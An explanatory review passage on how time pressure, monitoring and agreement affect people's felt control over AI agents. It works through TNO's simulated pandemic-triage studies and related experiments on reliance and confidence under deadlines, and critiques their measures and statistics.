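# How time pressure, monitoring and agreement affect people's sense of control over an AI teammate

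## What the claim says and what "control" means in it

In a human-AI team, a person shares a task with an AI agent, a program that can choose and act towards a goal with some independence. The agent may only give advice, do part of the work, or do all of it on instructions given beforehand. The person leading the team usually has to answer for the result, including the agent's work, and may feel more or less in control of that result.

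Suppose a doctor is on duty in an emergency unit during a pandemic. The hospital has three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and seriously ill patients arrive faster than beds become free. The doctor sends each patient to intensive care, to the ward or home, and patients get worse while they wait. An AI agent working with her can show her how other patients fared and recommend a bed, sort some of the patients itself, or sort all of them by rules she gave it before the shift. When the last bed fills, the doctor may feel that she directed what happened or that it happened without her direction. That feeling is separate from whether she could actually have changed what happened.

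### The claim and its conditions

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, built this scene as a computer simulation and put volunteers in the doctor's role. Before they describe the experiment, they set out what they expect to make a person feel in control. On their account the feeling suffers when a decision has to come so fast that the person has little or no time to evaluate what the agent proposes. It also suffers when the agent behaves completely differently from what the person thinks they told it to do. It grows when the person has the time and skill to monitor the agent, and understands and endorses its suggestions. That makes five conditions:

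1. Time to evaluate: the person has long enough, before the decision takes effect, to weigh the agent's proposal.
2. Monitoring: the person follows what the agent does closely enough, with enough time and skill, to notice a problem.
3. Understanding: the person knows why the agent advises or does something, well enough to predict and judge it.
4. Endorsement: the person judges the agent's suggestion to be right, which is more than understanding it and more than letting it pass.
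5. No perceived deviation: the agent's behaviour matches what the person believes they instructed. (An agent that follows a badly worded instruction to the letter can still deviate in this sense.)

The authors offer all this as reasoning, before presenting any data of their own. They write that haste "likely" hampers the person and that an agent that acts independently "may" leave the person feeling out of control. Their sentence on monitoring, understanding and endorsement has neither a hedge nor a citation. The only citation in the passage supports the claim that a person with little time cannot trace where the agent's advice came from, and that this affects trust in the agent. The authors never explicitly say that haste also lowers the feeling of control, although the context makes clear that they mean it. Their experiment compared three ways of dividing the work between human and agent.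 It did not vary the five conditions one at a time, so it cannot show which of them affect the feeling of control.

The claim joins monitoring, understanding and endorsement with "and", so it doesn't predict how much in control a doctor would feel if she understood the agent's advice perfectly but thought it was wrong. She might feel more in control because she caught the mistake, or she might feel less. Monitoring and understanding also take time, so an experimenter who shortens the time for a decision probably disrupts both of them too.

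Van den Bosch and colleagues propose to assess the feeling of control by showing people critical moments of the task afterwards and asking whether they had enough time to monitor, whether they had the relevant information, and whether they are content with the team's decisions. These questions come very close to asking about the conditions that are supposed to affect the feeling. If a researcher measures the feeling this way and finds that it rises with time to monitor, the result shows little, because time to monitor was already part of the measure. A fair test has to ask about the feeling separately from those conditions.

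### Felt control and actual control

Felt control is a person's sense of directing what the human-AI team does. Actual control is their power to change what the team does, whether or not they feel they have it. The TNO paper calls felt control "subjective control". It starts from Perceptual Control Theory, a psychological theory that people act to reach their goals despite disturbances, and assumes that one of a team leader's goals is to keep the team from violating the values she wants to secure.

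Suppose the doctor's screen lists each placement the agent makes, with a button to reverse it. On Monday, a software fault has disabled the button, and nobody knows. The doctor reads every placement in good time, understands it, agrees with it and never presses the button, and the agent does what she asked. All five conditions hold, and she feels in control, although she could not have reversed any placement. On Tuesday, the button works. The agent sends home a frail man with moderate symptoms, as her rules require, but she has forgotten how she worded them and thinks the agent is ignoring her. She feels that she has lost control of the team, even though she could still press the button to bring the man back.

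A milder version of Monday occurs in the laboratory. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a game in which people steered a dot across a screen while a computer silently ignored their wrong commands. When the game responded with a delay, which made it very hard, players reported a stronger sense of causing what happened with this help than when the computer carried out every command. They had less say over the dot's movements and felt more. (One could reply that they had more control over what they cared about, which was getting the dot to its goal. That is fair, and it shows that actual control needs an object: control of each step and control of the result can come apart.)

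The requirements for actual control look somewhat different from the TNO list. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen on medical AI, which names four things a clinician needs for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. The TNO conditions include counterparts to time and knowledge, but not to authority or the ability to intervene. Monday's doctor lacks that ability to intervene. The commentary rightly leaves out endorsement, which is a TNO condition, because agreeing with a decision doesn't give anyone the power to change it.

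Felt control also depends on the person. The TNO paper cites evidence that people differ in how much control they generally believe they have over machines, and that this belief affects how they judge particular cases. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, a review of work on emotion and control, distinguishes such beliefs, which researchers sometimes treat as stable personality traits, from a momentary sense of agency that can rise and fall within a task. The TNO claim concerns the momentary feeling, so comparing one person across several situations is safer than comparing different people.

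### Meaningful human control

The TNO paper presents felt control as one part of meaningful human control, a phrase that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the idea its best-known philosophical form, with two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, is that at least one human involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold them to account for it.

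Neither condition requires the person at the screen to direct the system. The relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators, so an emergency unit could satisfy both conditions even if the doctor on duty has little power over the system and feels that she has little. Her presence is also not enough to satisfy the conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. This operator is "in the loop" but lacks the information or the options to influence anything morally important.

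They do bring in felt control at one point, writing that even if commanders have a strict legal duty, a weapon system may fall outside meaningful human control if they lack the training and experience to perceive its actions as their own. The TNO group gives felt control a larger role. Its earlier paper, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), made experienced control one of three measurable dimensions of meaningful human control. In the group's view, a team whose agents act entirely alone can still be under meaningful human control if its behaviour fits the guidelines and human moral values and the humans feel that they have control.

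Van den Bosch and colleagues call the other two components normative and moral control. A person has normative control when the team's decisions follow guidelines from an outside authority, such as a medical federation, and moral control when they get the team to act according to their own moral values. The two can conflict. Dutch triage guidelines for the pandemic gave some priority to health workers who caught the virus on duty. If the doctor thinks a patient's profession should never count, an agent that gives the last bed to a nurse infected on duty follows the guidelines but acts against the doctor's values.

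Guidelines also don't settle every case. The TNO authors ask how a doctor should choose between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one when the rules favour both youth and fitness. The doctor then has to rely on her own values, which may not settle the choice either. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) uses this kind of difficulty to challenge both tracking and tracing. If human reasons leave a choice open, it is unclear what a system that responds to them should do.

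In these two terms, "control" means that what the team did matched some standard, which can happen by luck. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a team can comply with guidelines by luck, and they call compliance a weak measure of normative control. A team can therefore follow every rule even if nobody in it has control or feels in control.

### The sense of agency

Much of the evidence that bears on felt control comes from experimental psychology, where the usual term is the sense of agency: the experience of causing an action and its effects. Someone flips a switch, the room lights up, and they feel that they did it. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, describe an influential view of how this arises. The brain's motor system predicts the effect of a movement, and the closer the actual effect comes to the prediction, the stronger the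 feeling. (The same authors argue that the ease of selecting an action also contributes, before any effect appears.)

Perceived deviation resembles the laboratory case because both involve a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. But in the laboratory the person predicts their own movement, whereas the doctor compares the agent's conduct with an instruction she may have given an hour ago. A laboratory result therefore does not necessarily apply to the doctor.

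In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) separates the experience of making a decision from the experiences of moving one's body and causing an outcome, and observes that researchers have mostly studied outcomes and hardly studied decisions. AI advice affects the decision. A doctor who clicks "intensive care" because the agent suggested it moves her own hand and sees the patient move on the screen, but it is doubtful whether she made the decision.

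Psychologists measure the sense of agency directly, by asking people about it, or indirectly, through intentional binding. Intentional binding is people's tendency to judge the time between their voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the time between two events they did not cause. Kong warns that binding may reflect only causality or predictability, and that the direct and indirect measures often disagree. So a change in binding is weaker evidence about felt control than a change in what people report.

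In a team, people can also feel control over more than their own actions. When the agent sorts a patient by itself, the doctor does not start the action. For that reason, Pagliari and colleagues set aside the feeling of initiating an action and ask what lets a person feel control over the effects of something a machine did, which is close to the question in the TNO paper.

### Why the feeling matters

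The feeling of control matters, even though a person can feel in control of something she cannot change, because the power to intervene has no effect until someone uses it. Tuesday's doctor has a working button, but she still has to look at the list, see the error and believe it is her job to press the button. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid closer attention to events under their own control, and others in which brain responses to errors weakened as the sense of agency fell. They also cite a study of supervised automated driving in which reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but the drivers still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. The driving result is the least conclusive, because automation also leaves drivers with less to do, which alone could explain why they disengaged. Pagliari and colleagues themselves present the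 loss of agency only as a potential explanation.

The feeling of control is also related to whether people accept responsibility. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes how users may wrongly discount their own part in a decision, say that "the system decided", and follow a questionable diagnosis without scrutiny. People can also make the opposite mistake. Monday's doctor, for example, might blame herself for a death she could not have prevented. In interviews, the ambulance nurses whom van der Waa and colleagues studied in a triage simulation reported feeling less control and less responsibility when the consequences of a decision emerged much later. Such interviews cannot show whether feeling less control makes people feel less responsible or the reverse.

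People's sense of control may also affect whether they use an agent at all. Pagliari and colleagues point to a study in which a weaker sense of agency made a system less acceptable to its users. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students with a general-purpose AI agent, cites earlier findings that people feel more control and satisfaction when they hand over a task themselves, while a system that takes over unasked can provoke resistance. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults, respondents' written answers favoured agents that do much of a task while a human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. This last finding is about the actual control people say they want, and a design could appear to give them that control without doing so.

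Designers may even have a reason to create an illusion of control. Pagliari and colleagues note that such illusions are common in work with automated systems and that inducing one might keep an operator engaged, though they would weigh this benefit against the ethical questions. The benefit also depends on the operator having some real power to act. On Monday, an engaged doctor would spot the agent's mistake sooner, but the button she pressed would do nothing.

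## The triage experiments behind the claim

The TNO researchers used their simulated emergency unit in two studies. In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues watched and interviewed seven health professionals as they worked through the simulation with an AI agent. In February 2021, Van den Bosch and colleagues gave much the same task to 21 people without medical training, who rated their experience in questionnaires. The second study's results came out in 2025, but both sets of data are older than most AI systems people work with today. The agents in both studies were simple programs that followed fixed rules.

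The two studies had different results on felt control. The health professionals said they felt in control when they could influence decisions directly, but not when the agent decided everything. The lay participants tried the same three team designs, but their ratings of control did not differ significantly between the designs. The questionnaire probably explains much of this difference, because none of its statements mentions control.

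### The task and the three team designs

In each round, the participant places sixteen patients. Clicking on a patient opens a card with the severity of their symptoms, general fitness, age, gender, family situation and profession. A patient may die before the participant reaches them. More patients have severe symptoms than intensive care has beds for, so a participant who follows the guidelines for each patient in turn soon runs out of beds. Van den Bosch and colleagues told participants only that a shift usually brings 12 to 20 patients, so they could not know which patient would be the last to need a bed.

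Participants did one round alone before they worked with an agent. They then tried three team designs.

In the advice design, the person makes every decision. The agent displays figures from earlier patients, such as the chance of surviving with each kind of care, and recommends a placement. In the interview study, the recommendations came from ten non-experts, whom the researchers had asked beforehand to place each patient as if beds were unlimited.

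When the work is divided, the agent places some patients and leaves others to the person, especially those who pose a moral dilemma, such as two patients with equal claims to the last bed. The health professionals could change this allocation at any time.

The autonomous agent places every patient. Before the round, the person answers questions about whether age, gender, family situation and profession should count when beds are scarce, and the agent uses the answers to score each patient. The researchers call this "supervised autonomy", although the person can only watch during the round and cannot stop the agent. They can use what they learn only to give better instructions next time.

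Besides differing in who decides, these designs differ in pace and information. The autonomous agent set the pace, and only the advising agent displayed survival figures. Five of the health professionals missed having them once they moved on to divided work. So if someone feels more in control with an advising agent, the reason could be their authority, the pace, the information or a mix of these.

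### What the health professionals said

Four of the professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital, although the researchers call the group ambulance nurses at one point. Each session lasted about two hours. The professionals thought aloud during the rounds, and after each round with an agent they rated a set of statements, which the interviewer used to start a conversation. They found the simulation fairly realistic, giving both the triage scenario and its sources of stress about 76 points out of 100.

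With the advising agent, the participants found the work strenuous but reported adequate control. Most said they could cope with the time pressure, partly because the survival figures helped them. They said they took advice that matched their first opinion as confirmation, and many took conflicting advice as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors in general decide, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually reflected the choices of the ten non-experts, so a professional who gave way to it was deferring to people who knew less about triage.

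The thesis *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a related experiment in which people did pandemic triage with advice from either a biased or an unbiased agent. Neither agent gave explanations, and people with the biased agent did not correct for its bias. This supports the interviews with evidence of what people decided, not just how they said they decided.

We can't tell from either study whether people endorsed the advice they followed. Someone who drops their own view when the agent disagrees may have been convinced, or may simply have given in. Under the TNO claim, people should feel more in control only if they were convinced.

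The agents in the interview study also gave explanations, but the professionals mostly didn't read them. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Another ignored the explanations because he assumed the agent represented other doctors anyway. When they did open one, it was usually because the agent had disagreed with them. Afterwards they rated the explanations in the advice round 3.38 out of 5 for usefulness, but they also told the interviewer they'd had no time to judge them properly. The rating is therefore better evidence of how useful they thought explanations could be than of how useful these were.

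Divided work split the group. Five said they struggled to keep an overview. They felt they had to follow all the patients, including the agent's, because every bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use. Watching the agent while treating their own patients took more effort than they could spare. The other two felt no such pressure. They had noticed that the agent followed the values they had given it, so they left its patients to it and concentrated on their own. (One professional missed this round because of a technical problem, so these counts, which add up to seven, cannot be quite right.)

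The difficulty the five described fits the monitoring condition, since they lacked the time to follow the agent and felt less in control. The other two are harder to place because they no longer felt a need to monitor. They described confidence that the agent would decide well, which is closer to trust than to a sense of directing it. All the professionals valued the option to overrule the agent's allocation and said it added to their sense of control, though they did not always use it. Two said they left patients with the agent without reviewing its explanations because reviewing took too long.

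All the professionals were uncomfortable that they could not overrule the autonomous agent. Four said they felt no motivation to supervise, because the pace was stressful and they had no overview. One said, "I do not feel part of a team." The professionals also felt less responsible for patients than in either of the other designs. Yet two said the agent had complied with their values, and three said they understood its reasoning, although one added that understanding it did not mean always agreeing with it. Nobody felt that answering the questions about values beforehand had given them control over what the agent did.

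This round is the most informative one for the TNO claim. At least some professionals met two of the five conditions, since they understood the agent and saw no departure from their instructions, but they still did not feel in control. They said they lacked the power to intervene, which is not one of the five conditions. Six of the seven liked this design least, and the seventh favoured it only if the human could overrule the agent. Perhaps understanding an agent makes people feel in control only if they can act on what they understand. However, the autonomous agent also decided so fast that all seven felt overwhelmed. They lacked enough time and adequate monitoring as well as the power to intervene, and the interviews don't show which of these mattered most.

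Every professional tried the designs in the same order, with the autonomous agent last, so tiredness or growing familiarity could have affected the comparison. Van der Waa and colleagues had also predicted in writing before the study that people would experience complete control with the advising agent and feel uncomfortable supervising the autonomous one, and such expectations can lead an interviewer to steer a conversation unintentionally. The counts are also inconsistent, with three of the seven professionals preferring the advice design in one passage and all seven in another. The broad preference for direct influence appears throughout the paper, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

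### The experiment with lay participants

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested whether their measures of control could detect differences between the three designs. Their 21 participants were 19 to 47 years old, had higher education and liked technology. All of them did the round without an agent first and then the three designs in random order, which removes one weakness of the interview study. This study has a different weakness, because each design had its own series of sixteen patients. The researchers made the series similar, but any difference in difficulty would look like an effect of the design.

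The researchers measured felt control in two ways. After every round, participants rated four statements on a five-point scale. The researchers also showed them the decisions for four randomly chosen patients and asked how content they were with each. To compare the rounds, the researchers used a Friedman test, which ranks each person's ratings across the rounds and checks whether some rounds consistently rank higher than others.

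For the four statements, the test gave a chi-square of 6.17, with ratings from 19 people. If team design made no difference at all, differences at least this large would still turn up about 10% of the time. For contentment, the chi-square was 3.74 with 21 people, which corresponds to about 29%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference significant, and neither result comes close enough. Several other measures did change with the design:

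| Measure | Statistic | Difference between designs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated control | χ² = 6.17 (N = 19) | Not significant |
| Contentment with decisions | χ² = 3.74 (N = 21) | Not significant |
| Moral load | χ² = 9.44 (N = 19) | Lowest with the autonomous agent |
| Liking the task | χ² = 10.3 (N = 21) | Lowest with the autonomous agent |
| Finding the task believable | χ² = 9.46 (N = 21) | Lowest with the autonomous agent |
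| Compliance with guidelines | F = 18.79 | Highest with divided work, lowest without an agent |
| Surviving patients | F = 33.7 | Highest with advice and with divided work |
| Compliance with own moral values | F = 2.49 | Not significant |

Moral load here means the effort of weighing moral principles in a decision.

In their abstract, the authors describe the measures as "sufficiently sensitive" to detect effects of team design, and write that people with an advising agent or divided work "were able to exercise more control". That was true only because the researchers had built the designs that way. With the autonomous agent, nobody could influence a decision once the round began. A reader could easily mistake the phrase for a finding that people felt more control, but the experiment produced no such finding.

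The authors go further in their conclusion and write that the measurements of subjective control specifically were sensitive enough. As evidence, they cite lower ratings for believability, engagement and moral load with the autonomous agent, and add that people are more likely to be discontented with its decisions. But their methods section lists believability, liking and moral load separately from subjective control. Average contentment was lowest with the autonomous agent, but the difference was not significant. Neither of the two measures they had assigned to subjective control detected a difference.

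One could defend the conclusion by pointing to the earlier study, but moral load could fall with the autonomous agent whether or not felt control did. In the earlier study, van der Waa and colleagues had the professionals rate eight statements about control. The later experiment used four of these as its control scale and the other four as its moral load scale. If moral load is part of felt control, then part of felt control did change. However, all the moral load statements except the one about feeling responsible for patients refer to choices the participant had to make. A participant who has just watched an agent make every choice has little reason to agree with those three statements, such as the one about feeling uncomfortable with some of their choices.

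The results for guidelines and survival also need careful interpretation. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that teams comply best with guidelines when the human has the final word, but compliance was lowest in the round without an agent, where people had the final word on every patient. People may do best when they combine their own judgement with an agent's help, or they may have done badly in that round because it always came first and they were still learning the task.

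A single expert, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience, decided in advance which placements complied with the guidelines. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds would be free. A participant who put a fit but severely ill patient on the ward to save the last intensive care bed for someone worse off would therefore have been counted as breaking the guidelines. The researchers think many participants planned ahead like this, but acknowledge that their design cannot show whether anyone did.

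They list further limits themselves. The sample was small and well educated. People who have never done triage may struggle with the task, let alone with controlling an unfamiliar agent while doing it, so experienced staff might exert better control. Each decision also changed which beds were left, so two participants with the same patients soon faced different situations. The patient cards may have been too abstract to stir the feelings such decisions would cause in a hospital.

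### What the control questions measured

Participants rated how well these four statements (here in slightly simpler words) applied to them:

1. I found it difficult to keep an overview of the patients and the available resources.
2. I felt time pressure when making my choices.
3. For most patients, I made a decision that was appropriate at the time.
4. My decisions resulted in a good distribution of care among all patients.

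The statement about overview is close to the monitoring condition, and the one about time pressure is close to the condition that people need time to evaluate. The scale therefore has the same flaw as the questions the authors had proposed, because it includes two supposed causes of felt control in the measure itself. The other two statements are about whether the decisions were good, and none of the four is about whether the participant directed what the team did. By contrast, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, included a question on whether drivers had sufficient control.

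Suppose a researcher uses the TNO scale to test whether haste lowers felt control. She halves the time available for each patient, and a participant's rating for time pressure rises from 2 to 4. Because the scale treats high time pressure as a sign of low control, the average over the four statements drops by half a point even if the other three answers stay the same. The researcher would report that haste reduced felt control, although she would know only that people noticed having less time.

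The scale can also miss a real loss of control. Suppose an autonomous agent places patients sensibly and at a calm pace, and the participant can follow everything on the screen but can't stop the agent. She feels no time pressure, has a good overview and thinks the beds went to the right people. She may score near the top of the scale while feeling like a spectator. If people in the experiment felt less control with the autonomous agent but also less pressure to choose, these effects could have partly cancelled out in their scores.

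Van den Bosch and colleagues themselves point out that a participant might feel little control over the agent and still judge that care was well distributed, and that participants might have left out the agent's decisions when they rated "my decisions". They conclude that the statement about distribution may not be a good indicator of subjective control. The other statement about decisions is ambiguous in the same way, and the statement about time pressure when making choices has a similar problem when the agent makes all the choices.

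In the earlier study, Van der Waa and colleagues warned that their questionnaires were "by no means intended as stand-alone justified measures" and were meant to prompt open questions. An interviewer who hears that someone lost the overview can ask whether they also felt they had lost control. The later experiment relied on the ratings alone. This seems the most likely reason why the professionals described large differences in control while the lay participants' ratings did not differ significantly, though the small sample and the lack of medical experience may have contributed.

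Even with a better scale, this experiment could not have tested the TNO authors' expectation about time pressure, because patients arrived quickly in every round, with no slower arrival for comparison. Participants also said that they had not felt too much time pressure, which surprised the authors because the participants had rated the task as difficult.

### Rating control from memory

In the later experiment, both measures of felt control came after the round ended. Van den Bosch and colleagues list this as a limitation, because participants rate a remembered experience and may no longer clearly recall what deciding was like. One set of ratings also had to cover all sixteen patients, so a participant who felt in control for fourteen and helpless for two had to give a single answer, even though those two may be the ones that matter. Participants had also already received feedback on how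 the patients fared, which could affect how they remembered choosing for them.

Showing people their earlier decisions should help them remember. The authors had proposed showing critical moments of the task, but for lack of time they picked four of the sixteen patients at random. If three of the sixteen posed a serious dilemma, a random choice of four would miss all three about 39% of the time. The authors also asked participants only how content they were with those decisions, and a person can be content with a decision someone else made for them.

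The health professionals thought aloud during the rounds, so they relied less on memory, but talking while placing patients may have added to the time pressure they complained about. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise that asking for ratings in the middle of a round would interrupt the task in a similar way. They suggest that researchers instead reconstruct the situation afterwards, let the participant make the decision again and interview them about it. That could bring back more of the original feeling, but the participant would be deciding a second time and might already know what happened to the patient.

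## Time pressure and decision speed

The lay participants in the TNO experiment worked at a fast pace without feeling too much time pressure. The pace of a task is therefore different from a person's sense of being rushed, and both are different from the speed of the agent. In its claim about haste, TNO does not distinguish among the three.

A deadline limits how long the emergency doctor can think about one proposal. For example, she might have ten seconds to accept or reject each recommendation before the bed goes to another patient. If she has no deadline but the agent places a patient every two seconds, she can study any placement for as long as she likes, but the agent makes five more for every ten seconds she spends on it. Felt urgency is her sense that she has to hurry. A crowded waiting room can cause it without any deadline, and an experienced doctor may feel calm with ten seconds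 per patient.

The remedies differ too. A longer deadline gives the doctor more time to think about a recommendation, but it doesn't help her keep up with an agent that has already moved on to other patients. She can keep up only if the agent waits for her or does less. Practice may make her feel less rushed without giving her more time.

Researchers have mostly studied deadlines rather than the speed of the agent. The most relevant evidence on agent speed is still the TNO interviews about the autonomous agent, which cannot separate the effect of its speed from the effect of people having no way to overrule it.

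The TNO argument about haste has three steps:

1. When a decision has to come fast, the person evaluates less of what the agent proposes.
2. A person who evaluates less feels less in control.
3. A person who evaluates less cannot trace where the agent's advice came from, which changes how much they trust the agent.

The claims about control and trust both depend on the claim that haste cuts evaluation, which also has the best evidence.

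### Whether haste cuts evaluation

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Two medicines would work, but one treated more of the symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It picked the better medicine about 60% of the time, the less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

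Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Participants under time pressure also saw two clocks, one for the session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero and kept running, but nobody had to stop, so the pressure came mostly from feeling hurried.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks or without them:

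| Group | Measure | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Seconds per alien | 76 | 41 |
| Advice first | Followed inferior or wrong advice | 41% | 59% |
| Advice first | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first | Seconds per alien | 79 | 55 |
| Own answer first | Followed inferior or wrong advice | 36% | 44% |
| Own answer first | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No AI | Seconds per alien | 86 | 44 |
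| No AI | Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.51 |

(For accuracy, the best medicine earned 1 point and the inferior one half a point.)

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant (p = 0.008). Among people who answered first, the rise was smaller and was reported as marginal. Hurried people seem to check advice less, especially when they see it before forming their own view.

However, the 59% includes cases in which the AI recommended the inferior medicine, which still worked, as participants could easily verify. Someone in a hurry might check that the recommended medicine works and stop looking for a better one. That person has evaluated the advice less thoroughly but hasn't followed it blindly.

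The smaller experiment, with 159 people, had a less clear result. Participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without clocks. Those who saw the advice first followed bad advice 56% of the time with the clocks and 51% without them, which was not a significant difference. The researchers noticed that people who had already worked with the clocks kept up their fast pace without them. They may still have felt hurried, or they may have learned to do the puzzles quickly. Either way, removing a deadline may not immediately restore the care people took before it.

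People also differed a lot in how often they followed bad advice, and those who did so often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. In the larger experiment, the half of participants who followed bad advice least were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without an AI, even under time pressure, so hurrying doesn't stop everyone from evaluating the AI's advice.

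Experts responded to time pressure in a similar way. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a timer counted down ten seconds. After 7.5 seconds, the software blurred the image and any AI advice, which directly limited the time for evaluating them, although the experts could still enter an estimate after the timer ran out.

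The researchers measured reliance by how far an expert moved from their own first estimate relative to the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it. Reliance measures how far experts moved from their first estimate toward the AI's, where 0 means they kept their own and 1 means they adopted the AI's. For example, if an expert's first estimate was 40%, the AI's was 60% and the expert settled on 52%, the expert moved 12 of the 20 points, a score of 0.6. The p-value was 0.005 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a rise. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.01, which is still good evidence of a small shift.

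The researchers had also expected time pressure to make experts favour advice that confirmed their own mistakes. They examined cases in which the final estimate was wrong and the expert's first estimate and the AI's had both erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the expert's first estimate, the further the expert's final estimate was from the AI's. This link was slightly weaker with the timer (a coefficient of 0.56) than without it (0.65), the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that hurried experts rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them, which would mean that time pressure makes experts use their own judgement less to filter the advice. However, the researchers did not formally test the difference between the two coefficients.

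The health professionals in the TNO interviews fit the same pattern, since they mostly didn't read the agent's explanations. So haste probably reduces evaluation in many tasks, and the timing of the advice affects how much harm this does. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, some with a very reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. Time pressure made decisions worse, and an aid reduced the damage only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Swaroop and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the advice came before or after that assessment. Perhaps the order mattered less in their task because people could keep studying the puzzle after time ran out.

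### Whether hurried people feel less in control

None of these experiments measured felt control. Swaroop and colleagues measured reliance, accuracy and time, and afterwards asked how difficult the task was and how helpful the AI had been. The pathology experts rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. When they had the AI's advice, their confidence averaged 3.65 without the timer and 3.63 with it. This difference is tiny, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance, though they write that time pressure generally reduced confidence.

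Being confident in an estimate is also different from feeling that one directed it. A pathologist who copies the AI's number may be confident because she thinks the AI counts cells better than she does. The result shows that experts can move towards an AI's advice while feeling about as sure of their answers as before, but it doesn't show whether they felt those answers were still theirs.

The measure closest to felt control is a rating of felt responsibility in a military task. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.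 Participants had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks and 4 seconds in others, and the next scenario began if they ran out of time. In some blocks, an AI recommended a decision after they had reviewed the scenario. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt for their decision on a scale from −100 to 100.

Average felt responsibility fell from 73.26 when people had 15 seconds to decide to 70.82 when they had 4 seconds, a significant but small difference on a 200-point scale. The fall was somewhat larger in the morally difficult scenarios, from 73.82 to 70.28. AI advice lowered ratings more than time pressure did, from an average of 75.22 when people decided alone to 69.11 when the AI advised them.

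This gives some support to the TNO expectation but falls well short of confirming it. The figures for time pressure combine decisions made with and without the AI, and the authors report no sign that time pressure lowered responsibility ratings more when the AI was advising. Time pressure may make people feel less responsible for anything they do. Feeling responsible can also differ from feeling in control. A cadet may know that he chose to attack and still think that having only four seconds excuses him. The authors connect the lower ratings to over-reliance on the AI, but this is a guess, because they don't report how often anyone followed its recommendations.

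In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured self-confidence in an experiment with 30 computing students. Each student played Pac-Man alone for five minutes, then handed the game over to an AI agent that paused about every 50 steps to ask which way to go. In one five-minute round the student could take as long as they liked to answer, and in the other the agent ignored any answer that took more than five seconds. Half of the students had the hurried round first.

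Eight of the 15 students who started with the five-second limit agreed afterwards that their self-confidence had decreased, compared with none of the 15 who started without a limit. The difference is significant (p = 0.002), but it is an effect of order, because everyone did both rounds and filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end. Students who started with the limit reported lower confidence even though their last round had no limit. Shajari and colleagues suspect that starting without a limit let people see what their own advice contributed to the game. If so, the result is relevant to felt control, since people who can see the effect of their input have some reason to feel that they are directing the result. But the students rated their self-confidence rather than their sense of control, and the agent was asking them for advice, which reverses the usual roles.

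Less evaluation may not always lower felt control. A doctor who skims the agent's placements has less chance to notice the bad ones, so she may finish her shift feeling that everything went as she wanted. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard argued that people feel more agency when an action is easier to select, and a recommendation makes a hurried choice easier. But a doctor who knows she is skimming may feel uneasy even if every placement she sees looks fine. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether she thinks she should have checked.

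A proper test would set different deadlines for different people, record how much they evaluated, and ask them directly how far they felt they had directed what happened. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey used a suitable way to measure evaluation in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. People had to uncover an X-ray image with the mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it each person had looked at before deciding. If people with less time uncovered less of the image, a weaker sense of control would support the TNO argument, and an equally strong one would count against it.

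### Relying more without trusting more

People in a hurry may follow an agent more often without trusting it more. Someone late for a train might follow his phone's directions, even though the same app sent him the wrong way last week, because he has no time to study a map. His trust, meaning his willingness to be vulnerable to the app because he expects it to get him there, may be as low as it was before.

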